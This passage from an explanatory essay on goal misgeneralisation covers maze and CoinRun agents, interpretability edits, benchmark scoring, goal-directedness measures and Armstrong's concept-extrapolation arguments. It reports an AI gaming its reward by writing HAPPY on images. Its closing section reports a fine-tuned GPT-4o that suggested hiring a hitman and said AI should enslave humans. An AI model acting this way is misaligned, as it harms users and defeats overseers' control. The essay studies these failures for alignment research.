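| Diamond | 3.5 | | |

Shape therefore outweighs colour only on average. Red and blue both outweigh diamond, which fits how the agent trained on a red diamond went for red objects.

The fitted model also produces much stronger blocking than the simple example. With its saliencies and starting value, the cross shape reaches a value of about 1.6 after training on a red cross alone, but only about 0.3 when training on a red diamond comes first.

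Entries for pairs of features measure how far training on one feature carries over to the other. The largest positive entry between two shapes is for the diamond and the circle, which are both filled. The ring's strongest positive link to another shape is with the hollow diamond. The network apparently groups these shapes partly by whether they are hollow, which might surprise a designer who thinks in terms of corners and curves.

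### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young compared the model with several alternatives. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. For the second column of results, they fitted the model only to single-stage agents and then used it to predict two-stage agents.

| Model | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents |
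|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last training stage works much worse than using both stages, so the whole training history matters. But in the first column, the model that ignores order does almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

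Order matters so little partly because of the choice of goals. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and eight trained on the same goal twice. In the simple version of the model, order makes no difference for these 56 agents. Even for a red cross and a red diamond, training on both at once would give each shape a value of about 3.3, not far from 4 and 3.2.

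The second column is a better test of whether the order of the stages matters. A model that ignores order is the same as the full model when there is only one stage, so both should learn the same saliencies from the single-stage agents. The full model's lower error on two-stage agents then comes from how it combines the stages. This is modest evidence for successive projection, from one set of experiments.

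Some of the remaining error comes from treating an object's value as the sum of a colour value and a shape value. When Brown and Young fitted these feature values directly to each agent's behaviour, the error was 0.125. Giving every object its own value reduced it to 0.092. Some agents therefore valued particular combinations of colour and shape, which a sum of separate feature values cannot represent. A designer could easily intend a goal that depends on such a combination, such as "get red crosses".

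After fitting to all the data, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs that were not near-ties. This fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object. This restriction does not change which object the agent reached more often, but it brings in more pairs where the agent seldom reached either, which are presumably harder to predict.

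### One agent for each training history

Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting parameters and other random choices. They argue that the many similar training histories largely substitute for repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less so for individual agents such as the red diamond agent.

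The random seed can strongly affect which feature an agent pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow line. In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in their seeds. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem. Most could still find their way through the maze.

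The explanation seems to be how screens encode colour. The network receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem. It detects only one of the two objects, though an observer would call its choice a preference for colour over shape.

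This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and expected them all to behave alike. Instead, the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. An evaluator who trains one agent per training history would probably miss such an agent, or mistake it for the typical result.

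Brown and Young's work also weakens the original finding that colour outweighs shape. When the game shrank its images for Langosco and colleagues' agent, the line vanished in about half the mazes and the gem in only about a fifth. In the largest mazes, the objects still visible were one to four pixels in size, too small to have much shape. Brown and Young drew each object on a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and shape usually outweighed colour. Neither result supports a general rule about colour and shape, because saliency depends on both the network and how the game draws its objects.

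### Inside a maze agent

Brown and Young inferred their agents' values from behaviour, but Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, this mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

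The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. Only the length of the path affects the reward, so the mouse seems to respond to cheese that looks near.

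Mini and colleagues then examined the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Halfway through, this network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 channels, the high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

A channel can track the position of the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the mouse's most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by encoding where the cheese is, though they also carry some other information.

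When Mini and colleagues set just one of 32,768 activations to a high value, in a single channel, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing all 11 channels that track it, so other parts of the network must track it too.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a mouse that passes the cheese failed to detect it or detected it and went elsewhere. The channels tracked the cheese's position as it was moved around the maze, even though the mouse often ignored cheese far from the corner, so a missing concept is unlikely to explain all the failures. Trinh and colleagues suspected a missing concept in their CoinRun agent, but its training never required it to locate the coin, whereas the mouse had to find cheese within a region.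 Mice trained with a region of size 1 or 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right of the maze.

### Removing a goal and strengthening one

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier forum post about the same project, describes a control in which the researchers added random numbers of similar size to the activations. This made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

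Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse seek cheese more often. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The two edits that would have corrected the agent therefore failed, and only those that moved it further from its intended goal worked.

The cheese vector may change what the network registers about the maze, rather than how strongly it pursues cheese. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it would then have no effect, because the network already registers the cheese. The single activation that redirects the mouse may likewise work by making the network register cheese where there is none. On this reading, the experiments found where the network stores the location of a goal, but not what determines whether the mouse pursues that goal or the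 corner.

According to the forum post, the researchers initially assumed that the mouse had two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, so they dismissed mazes where it did neither as exceptions. They later concluded that its goals were richer than these two. An algorithm that looks for exactly two candidate goals could make the same mistake.

A follow-up, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, more directly addresses the choice between cheese and corner. It identifies a channel near the end of the same network that makes the mouse go up when the channel's values are high. In mazes like those in training, high values reliably occurred when the path to the cheese led up. In other mazes, they often occurred when the path to the corner led up, and the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in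 which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent.

In that test, the cheese was always in the bottom right corner and the mouse started in the bottom left, so it seldom needed to go up. The same edit would probably make the mouse do worse if the cheese were at the top. The test shows that a signal that was reliable in training contributes to the failure, but the improvement depends on knowing where the cheese is.

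Researchers have since inspected other game-playing networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses one that plans its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. No one is known to have looked for Brown and Young's feature values inside their agents. The agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross would be a good place to start. If some of its channels track crosses, blocking has left the agent with a concept it rarely acts on, and an edit or a little more training might get the agent to use it. If none do, the agent would have to learn the concept from new mazes in which following red no longer leads to the goal.

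## What a score on these tests measures

A score on these tests reflects the help a method received as well as the method itself. Most of the methods described so far beat an ordinary agent, but with help that the ordinary agent lacked. Some received rewards in distinguishing levels, where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. Others observed such levels without receiving rewards, or relied on a person who already knew the intended goal.

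### What each learner received

| Learner | Reward in distinguishing levels | Unlabelled levels or images | Answers about the goal | What people chose by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoinRun agent | None | None | None | Nothing |
| CoinRun agent with 2% displaced coins | In about 2,000 levels | None | None | The coin's position as the thing to vary |
| Minimax regret agents | In every such level the adversary picks | None | None | Which parts of a level can change |
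| DivDis classifiers | None | Images whose features conflict | Usually 16 labels | The number of classifiers and the expected share of each answer |
| Prudent ACE agent | None | 50 levels | None | Apparently the number of candidate goals |
| ACE agent | None | 50 levels | One choice between two images | Apparently the number of candidate goals |
| CoinRun agent with an expert | None | The test levels, during play | The expert's actions | The expert's training |
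| Guided SCoBot in Pong | Almost none | None | None | The list of objects, without the opponent's paddle |
| Maze agent with GPT-4 feedback | None | 158 routes through new mazes | GPT-4's choices in 1,800 pairs | The goal, named in the prompt |

Extra information never lowers the best score a learner could reach, because the learner can ignore it. If an agent trained with rewards from 2,000 distinguishing levels collects more coins than ACE, which was trained without those rewards, the difference doesn't show that the agent's training method is better.

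Two learners can be ranked by their scores on the same test if one had all of the other's information and still did worse. Few pairs in the table meet this condition. The ACE agent, for example, did better than the prudent agent, but it had the same information plus one human answer. The gap of 6.28 percentage points therefore estimates how much that answer helped this algorithm, not how two algorithms compare.

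In most other pairs, each learner has information the other lacks, and which kind is easier to get depends on the application. If only a person can judge the outcome, providing rewards in 2,000 levels takes 2,000 judgements, so a method that needs one answer is far more attractive even if it scores lower.

Even two CoinRun scores may not be comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their result for the ordinary agent differs considerably from the original result. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines.

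### Rescaling the CoinRun score

Because an agent that only moves right already gets the coin in 55.50 per cent of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels, a raw success rate overstates skill at finding coins. A more useful number is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves. With success rate $s$, baseline $b$ and ceiling $c$, this is

$$\frac{s-b}{c-b}.$$

ACE's success rate of 71.70 per cent is 16.20 points above the baseline. How much of the possible gain this represents depends on how often a perfect coin-seeker could succeed. If it could succeed in every level, ACE achieved about 36 per cent of the possible gain. If it could succeed in only 85 per cent of levels, ACE achieved about 55 per cent, and if it could succeed in only 75 per cent, about 83 per cent.

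The real ceiling on the score is what an agent with the same network would reach if it were trained from the start on levels with randomly placed coins and the game's real reward. Its failures would show how often the game is too hard for this kind of agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses such a control because some of its test mazes have no route to the cheese. It takes the return of agents trained only on levels from the test distribution as the best to expect. Armstrong and colleagues report no equivalent for CoinRun. The ceiling there is probably below 100 per cent, since the expert in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun experiment had trained with randomly placed coins and was still far from perfect.

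Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's margin over the baseline as more than four times the ordinary agent's, 16.20 points against 3.63. This ratio also depends heavily on the baseline's score, because the ordinary agent's margin is close to zero. If the baseline had scored 58 per cent, ACE's margin would have been 12 times the ordinary agent's, and if it had scored 52 per cent, less than three times.

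The always-right agent also plays clumsily, so it sometimes dies on the way to a coin that a more skilful agent running right would have hit by accident. Langosco and colleagues' baseline, which treats the coin as invisible to a trained agent, avoids this problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' levels, such an agent might score close to the ordinary agent's 59.13 per cent. With 59.13 per cent as the baseline, ACE would have achieved 31, 49 or 79 per cent of the possible gain under the same three ceilings.

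### More levels or more training runs

The standard error of about 0.2 points that 50,000 levels leave applies to one trained agent, not to a second run of the same training. Suppose a researcher trains $K$ agents and tests each on $n$ levels of its own. If the agents' true success rates vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average score has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{s(1-s)}{Kn}.$$

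Testing on more levels shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma$ were 5 points, testing one agent on 50,000 levels would estimate the method's average success with a standard error of 5 points. Testing ten agents on 1,000 levels each, as Shah and colleagues did for CoinRun, would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points with a fifth of the testing. With the same $\sigma$ and five runs per method, the 12.57-point gap between ACE and the ordinary agent would be about four standard errors.

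An average over runs can still mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with a black background, then gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. Many agents had no preference, and the rest split about evenly between red and green. An average preference near 50 per cent would wrongly suggest that none of them had a preference.

Rare agents, such as the single outlier among the 512 that the same researchers trained on a white line, are even harder to detect. If the true rate is one in 512, there is a 98 per cent chance that ten runs would produce no such agent, and an evaluator would need about 1,530 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train so many agents because they had simplified the maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. At the original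 speed, 1,530 runs would take one processor seven years.

### Counting what the agent did

A simple improvement is to score only the levels that separate the two goals. The always-right agent failed in 22,250 of the 50,000 CoinRun levels. ACE collected 8,100 more coins than this agent, so it succeeded in at least 8,100 (36 per cent) of the levels where the always-right agent failed. The true share is higher if ACE failed in any level where the always-right agent succeeded. Armstrong and colleagues could compute the exact figure from their records.

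The work on minimax regret defines a level as distinguishing if at least one agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly would do badly on the intended goal. A level with a coin on the ground directly in the agent's path can meet this definition because a perfect right-runner might jump over the coin, even though an ordinary right-runner would collect it. A stricter test would keep only levels where a trained agent misses the coin when it is invisible.

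Evaluators should also record how an agent fails. Every CoinRun episode has one of four outcomes, which evaluators could count on the same set of levels: the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, dies, or runs out of time elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to remain robustly capable in the new situations, and evaluators cannot establish this from the success rate alone.

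Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot each agent's preference against its capability, which they measure by how long the agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average and a random one about 96. The plots show which agents changed their preference without losing capability. The average can mislead, because an agent that plays most mazes perfectly but gets stuck in the others could average 200 steps, which looks worse than random, while its median is still 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this happen.

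They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object in about 20 per cent of mazes, so they count 80 per cent as a full preference for an object. Without this control, an agent that headed only for the gem would appear to prefer the line in about a fifth of mazes.

Maps of success by object position, like those of the cheese mazes, can reveal positions where an agent often fails, which an average hides. In CoinRun, a map could show the success rate by the coin's distance along the level and its height above the ground. An agent that collects coins by accident should do worst when they are on high ledges, while the success of an agent that seeks coins should depend mainly on how dangerous the route is.

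Pairwise choices, as in Brown and Young's mazes, can also reveal preferences the evaluator had no reason to suspect. But testing one agent on 276 pairs, with 100 episodes each, takes 27,600 episodes, and the result for a single pair can still have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### Measures of goal-directedness

These counts work only if the evaluator can list the goals an agent might have. Several researchers have tried to measure more generally how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

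For a single decision among $n$ actions, let $U(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ according to the goal. An imaginary pursuer of the goal picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(a,s)}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better one. If $\pi_\beta$ is this pursuer's policy, the measure is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right],$$

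averaged over the real agent's actions. Choosing the best $\beta$ allows for agents that pursue the goal imperfectly. For a longer task, the measure adds up the decisions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts systematic avoidance as fully goal-directed.

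The same example can represent goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the cheese was always on the left in training and the mouse learned always to go left. In training, the goals "reach the cheese" and "go left" both score 0.69. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, "go left" still scores 0.69 but "reach the cheese" scores zero. The measure identifies the proxy goal if the evaluator tests the agent where the two goals require different actions.

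This method can also lead an evaluator to conclude that an agent has a proxy goal when it is pursuing the intended one perfectly. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and an ideal agent went to the nearest one. As the goal became easier to reach, success provided less evidence that the agent was aiming for it, so the score for the true goal fell. When their algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, it found a narrower one containing only the nearest squares.

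The measure depends heavily on which variables the evaluator considers. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the evaluator has to exclude such trivial goals. A goal that involves an unmeasured variable can also go unnoticed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation may be intractable in large environments and requires running other policies in them.

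*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) scores a policy by the ratio of its probabilities under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The score therefore depends on which two ways the evaluator picks. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices has much the same weakness, because its result depends on the list of devices.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that performance doesn't separate effort from ability. Its formula has the same form as the rescaled CoinRun score. The baseline is an agent that acts at random, and the ceiling is what the tested agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities, so even a weak agent can get the maximum score.

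To estimate how well a model could do on a task, Everitt and colleagues split the task into parts and test each part separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They first record the model's errors when it only has to estimate a height, then simulate which tower a model with those errors would build. Most models did worse on the full task than in the simulation, often because they took too few measurements. The tests date from March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

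Applying the method to CoinRun would require separate tests of skills such as jumping onto a ledge or surviving a given route. To measure pursuit of the intended goal, the baseline would also have to be an agent that pursues the proxy skillfully. An agent that always moves right would surely collect more coins than one that presses random buttons, so the ordinary agent would appear to be pursuing coins if the baseline were random.

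*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because measures of behaviour depend on how the evaluator formalises goals and agents, and measures of a network's internal states depend on how the evaluator interprets those states. The limits above support this argument. It is a weaker objection to comparing two named goals, because an evaluator can still find out whether an agent follows the coin or runs to the right without deciding whether it "really" has a goal. However, the evaluator still chooses which two goals to compare.

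### When everyone knows the ambiguity

In CoinRun, that choice has been public since 2021. Anyone developing a method for the game knows that the features to separate are the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and this can shape the method even if nobody intends it to. Two candidate goals are enough because there are two features. The ACE agent explored the new levels mainly by moving right, which works well for finding coins in this game but would fail in one where the important object was behind the starting point.

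The right answer is also always the same, so a method with a built-in preference for objects over positions would pass CoinRun and the cheese maze without extrapolating anything. It would fail a version of CoinRun in which the intended goal was to reach the end of the level and the coin was only a decoration.

A test that hid its ambiguities from entrants would remove both advantages. The organisers would build games with many features, such as colours, shapes, positions and the order of events. In each game, several features would always accompany the reward during training, and the organisers would pick the intended one at random. Entrants would submit a training procedure without seeing the games. Every procedure would get the same number of unlabelled levels, practice steps and answers from a program with access to the intended goal.

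Because the goal is chosen at random, the value of the answers is easy to calculate. With four equally likely goals, a procedure that gets no answers can pick the right one in a quarter of games on average, though a cautious agent may sometimes satisfy several goals at once. Two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right goal if all four are on the procedure's list. The organisers should therefore report how often the list contains the intended goal separately from how often the agent achieves it. Some games should have no ambiguity, to detect procedures that report it where there is none. In others, two pairs of features that coincided in training should both stop coinciding. Each game would also need several training runs and a control agent that earns the real reward everywhere.

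Some recent benchmarks withhold only part of the test from developers. Danesh and colleagues' YRC-Bench (2025) has developers build a policy for when an agent should request help from an expert, without access to that expert or the test tasks. However, its tasks mostly test whether the agent lacks skill, rather than whether it has learned the wrong goal. HappyFaces withheld its test images but told entrants which two concepts to find.

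Brown and Young (2026) come closer, since they test predictions about agents whose training histories their model has not seen. In one test, they fitted the model only to agents trained without a distractor and then predicted the preferences of agents trained with one. The model had a lower error than every alternative they tried. But this tests a forecast of what agents will pursue, not a method for making them pursue the right thing. The competing features are always colours and shapes, and the data are public, so a later model could fit the data closely without working on any other kind of ambiguity.

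A withheld test still contains only ambiguities that its organisers thought of. By contrast, the opponent's paddle in Pong was an accidental shortcut that went unnoticed until Delfosse and colleagues read their agent's rules. Organisers could collect similar shortcuts from existing games and keep them secret until the entrants have submitted their methods. Each shortcut could be used only once, because publishing the results would reveal it.

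## Whether success in these games is progress on alignment

A method that gets agents to collect coins matters for alignment only if something similar would get more capable systems to do what people want. Armstrong thinks it would. He told Filan that he sees concept extrapolation as the very centre of alignment, because nobody has defined what people want, such as a safe and flourishing world, rigorously enough to cover the futures an AI could bring about.

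### One problem behind many

Armstrong's case rests partly on a pattern he sees in other proposals for safe AI, many of which restrict a system using a concept such as low impact or low power. People can easily identify examples of low and high impact today, but definitions that fit these examples fail in unusual situations. One proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. In typical situations such changes accompany gaining power or causing side effects, so the penalty limits both. Armstrong argues that this correlation fails in more general situations, which makes it a case of model splintering. A general method for extending concepts would then repair this proposal and many others.

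He also argues that even a narrow task requires value extrapolation if the system doing it is powerful enough. One well-known task that seems to need no knowledge of human values is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without wrecking the world. But a powerful system affects the world whatever it does, so it has to judge which effects matter. Suppose its work slightly unbalances the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass, and only human values make it the worse outcome. The system therefore needs some grasp of those values to know what "large" and "dangerous" mean.

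One could reply that the system needs only some knowledge of human values and can ask about the rest, as a good assistant would. Armstrong argues that *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to let people correct it, is itself an extrapolation, because people know well-intentioned assistants only in human form and someone has to extend that concept to a superhuman AI. His argument has some force, since a system that can predict how each wording of a question would change the answer could influence the answer through its choice of wording. Asking for instructions would then no longer serve the purpose it serves between people.

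Finally, Armstrong connects extrapolation to capability, because an AI becomes more capable largely by improving its model of the world, and a goal defined in terms of the old model can then go badly wrong. In a variation on HappyFaces, an AI earns reward for images labelled "happy" and later gains the ability to change the writing on them, so it can put HAPPY on an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the change in the AI's world model to trigger a matching change in its reward function.

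These arguments make a good case that many alignment problems have a common form, but not that they have a common solution. Armstrong wrote in 2020 that he could connect almost every recent post on AI safety to model splintering, and warned in the same passage that cure-alls cure nothing. When Filan asked whether work on face images would help with extending a concept like legal equality, Armstrong said that it might, and that the only way to find out was to try. The results so far give reason for doubt. Varying the coin's position near the end of the level fixed the problem in CoinRun, but agents in the maze still headed for the corner after similar variation. When a remedy doesn't carry over reliably between two small games, it would be surprising for one to carry over easily from games to a concept like "low impact".

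### Whether a concept has one right extension

According to Armstrong, some concepts have one clear extrapolation, some have several, and some are a mixture. He thinks physics is a misleadingly tidy example, because its underlying laws are surprisingly simple and older concepts turned out to approximate them. Even in physics, some concepts have no successor. The ancient Greek theory of air and fire has no real successor in modern physics, although its prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds.

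In his view, human values have no simple set of underlying laws, and he concludes that no theory guarantees either the success or the failure of value extrapolation. His favourite example of success is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Legal equality, he says, simplifies many contradictory feelings about fairness, and people who started again from the same feelings might build a different concept. It has also been easy to apply because humans are clearly distinct from other animals. People fight about it where the boundary is unclear, as with embryos, and human rights would be a more complicated idea if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

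The example supports Armstrong's claim that values can be extended without disaster, but it also shows how hard success is to define. Armstrong grants that votes for women seem to contradict what the declaration's authors wrote and intended, so an evaluator who checked the extension against their intentions would have rejected it. People today approve of the extension, but their judgement was shaped by the same history that produced it. This conflict cannot arise in CoinRun, because the designers' goal is the same before and after the coin moves.

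Armstrong poses a harder test in a 2020 post. He supposes that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, a concept that has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and several other things. Armstrong asks how Homer could have told the AI to extend the concept, and rules out the answer that he should have used modern concepts instead, since those will split too. He separates this from the case where only the AI is confused. More feedback will help if people know what they mean and have not said enough, but it won't be enough if their own concept has broken down. In all the games where agents ran past coins or cheese, only the AI was confused.

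### Two candidate goals or a billion

An obvious objection to CoinRun as a model of alignment is that it has two main candidate goals and that anyone can recognise both. A small calculation shows how much this simplifies the problem. Suppose a situation has $n$ yes-or-no features, which in training are always all present or all absent. There are $2^n$ possible combinations, and training gives the right answer for two of them. A rule that fits the training data can give either answer on each of the others, so the number of such rules is

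$$2^{\,2^n - 2}.$$

With two features, as in HappyFaces, there are four possible rules. With three there are 64, and with five about a billion. A person would have to answer $2^n - 2$ yes-or-no questions to identify one rule for $n$ features, which is 30 questions for five features and 1,022 for ten.

The ACE agent needed one answer because it chose between two goals that each depend on a single feature. Under that restriction, ten features would need only four answers. The number of answers therefore depends on what form human goals are allowed to take. Restricting them to single features is reasonable for coins, but a concept like fairness surely depends on combinations of features, and before the questions start, someone has to decide which combinations to consider. Armstrong accepts that designers build in judgements of this kind. His example is a programmer who tells a filter that list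 articles are likely to be clickbait, and may not notice that calling something "clickbait" already implies a view about what is good for readers.

His main reply is that an AI doesn't need the one correct extrapolation. It needs one from the family that people could accept and survive. He points out that most people could not say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that hardly any of their answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. Diminishing returns make such compromises possible. If an AI divides one unit of resources among candidate goals with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and maximises

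$$\sum_i w_i \ln x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the share that goes to goal $i$, the best division is $x_i = w_i$. No goal with any weight is left with nothing, and a small error in the weights causes only a small error in the shares.

This works well when there are few candidates. With 64 equally weighted goals that have nothing in common, the right one would get 1.6 per cent of the resources. Real candidates would overlap, since most versions of fairness agree about most cases, so the loss should be much smaller. But Armstrong concedes that the method fails for goals that are direct opposites. An AI can make paperclips and also help people flourish, but it cannot compromise between flourishing and a goal that values extreme suffering. It has to exclude the goal that values suffering beforehand.

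Armstrong also denies that he is building up from toy problems to superintelligence one step at a time. He describes image classification as the simplest non-trivial case on which to develop a theory, and compares it to the thought experiments that helped physicists develop relativity. This is a fair defence of studying toy problems, but it is weaker for those that fix the number of candidates in advance, because growth in that number is much of what a theory would have to handle.

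### Noticing the intended goal and adopting it

Some readers of Armstrong's work think that sufficiently capable AIs will solve the problem on their own. They argue that an AI dangerous enough to worry about could do science, which requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the same data and finding an experiment to separate them. Such an agent would see a coin in the middle of a level and realise that its rewards had never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the wall. It could then try each, or ask someone. In their view, an agent that couldn't do this would be too limited to do much harm.

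Armstrong's views support part of this argument. He believes that an AI with a good model of the world would have little trouble finding the intended goal among its hypotheses. For the AI that learns from videos of happy people, "make videos like these" fits the data best, but "make actual people happy" fits almost as well, and both fit far better than a theory about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He stresses that he has not proved this.

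But an agent that identifies the intended goal may still not pursue it. Experimenting only helps if the agent treats its goal as whatever people meant and is unsure what that is. An agent trained to run right doesn't treat its goal this way. Even if it became capable enough to work out that its designers wanted the coin, that knowledge wouldn't by itself change its policy. Something similar happened on a small scale in the maze, where the mouse's network tracked the position of the cheese even though the mouse often went to the corner instead.

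*A central AI alignment problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, identifies the same difficulty. Soares thinks that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. If he is right, the human answer in the ACE experiment settles only the easier question of where to aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning then does the aiming, in levels where the coin and the wall require different behaviour. This moved a small game-playing agent some way towards pursuing the coin, but it is little evidence about a system that understands its own training and could learn to produce rewarded behaviour for other reasons.

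Armstrong's proposed design would meet the objection better than the agent he tested. He takes corrigibility to mean removing one goal and installing another, and contrasts this with an agent that extends its goal as it learns. In hindsight, that agent should seem to have been gathering evidence about a single goal. It would have a reason to act on its discovery about the coin. The ACE agent, however, got a new reward function from outside and trained on it, which looks more like replacing a goal than extending one.

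### Skill that spreads without the goal

Soares also argues that at some point capabilities will generalise more easily than goals, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. CoinRun shows this problem on a small scale, because training on more levels with the coin at the wall improves an agent's skill without determining which goal it learns. Better generalisation alone could therefore make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

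A higher score is not enough to show progress on alignment, as a simple model illustrates. Let $c$ be the probability that an agent succeeds at whatever it pursues in a level, and $g$ the probability that it pursues the coin rather than the wall. If we ignore coins collected by accident, the agent gets the coin with probability $cg$ and competently pursues the wrong goal with probability $c(1-g)$. The numbers below are invented.

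| | $c$ | $g$ | Gets the coin | Reaches the wall instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After a gain in skill | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After a change of goal | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Both changes raise the share of coins by the same amount, but the first raises the rate of goal misgeneralisation by ten percentage points and the second lowers it by ten.

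Concept extrapolation is partly a capability. If the person in the ACE experiment had chosen the wall, the same procedure would presumably have produced an agent that was better at running to the wall. Armstrong's plan to sell value extrapolation to companies relies on this. He expected them to pay for algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations. A car that recognises pedestrians away from crosswalks, for example, is safer and more useful.

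The work still has some value for alignment. People cannot direct a system towards their goals unless it can represent those goals in new situations, and a method that lets a person redirect an agent with one answer gives people more control. Armstrong's answer to Soares is to link the two kinds of progress, so that every improvement in an AI's world model also updates its goal. Researchers could test this in the games by training agents of increasing skill and checking whether $g$ keeps pace with $c$. As of October 2026, nobody is known to have done so with ACE.

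### What insecure code taught a language model

Language models provide a test of generalisation outside games. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the answer was only code with a security flaw, without any comment.

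The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, and it also changed in ways unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They filtered out incoherent answers and had another copy of GPT-4o score the rest for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

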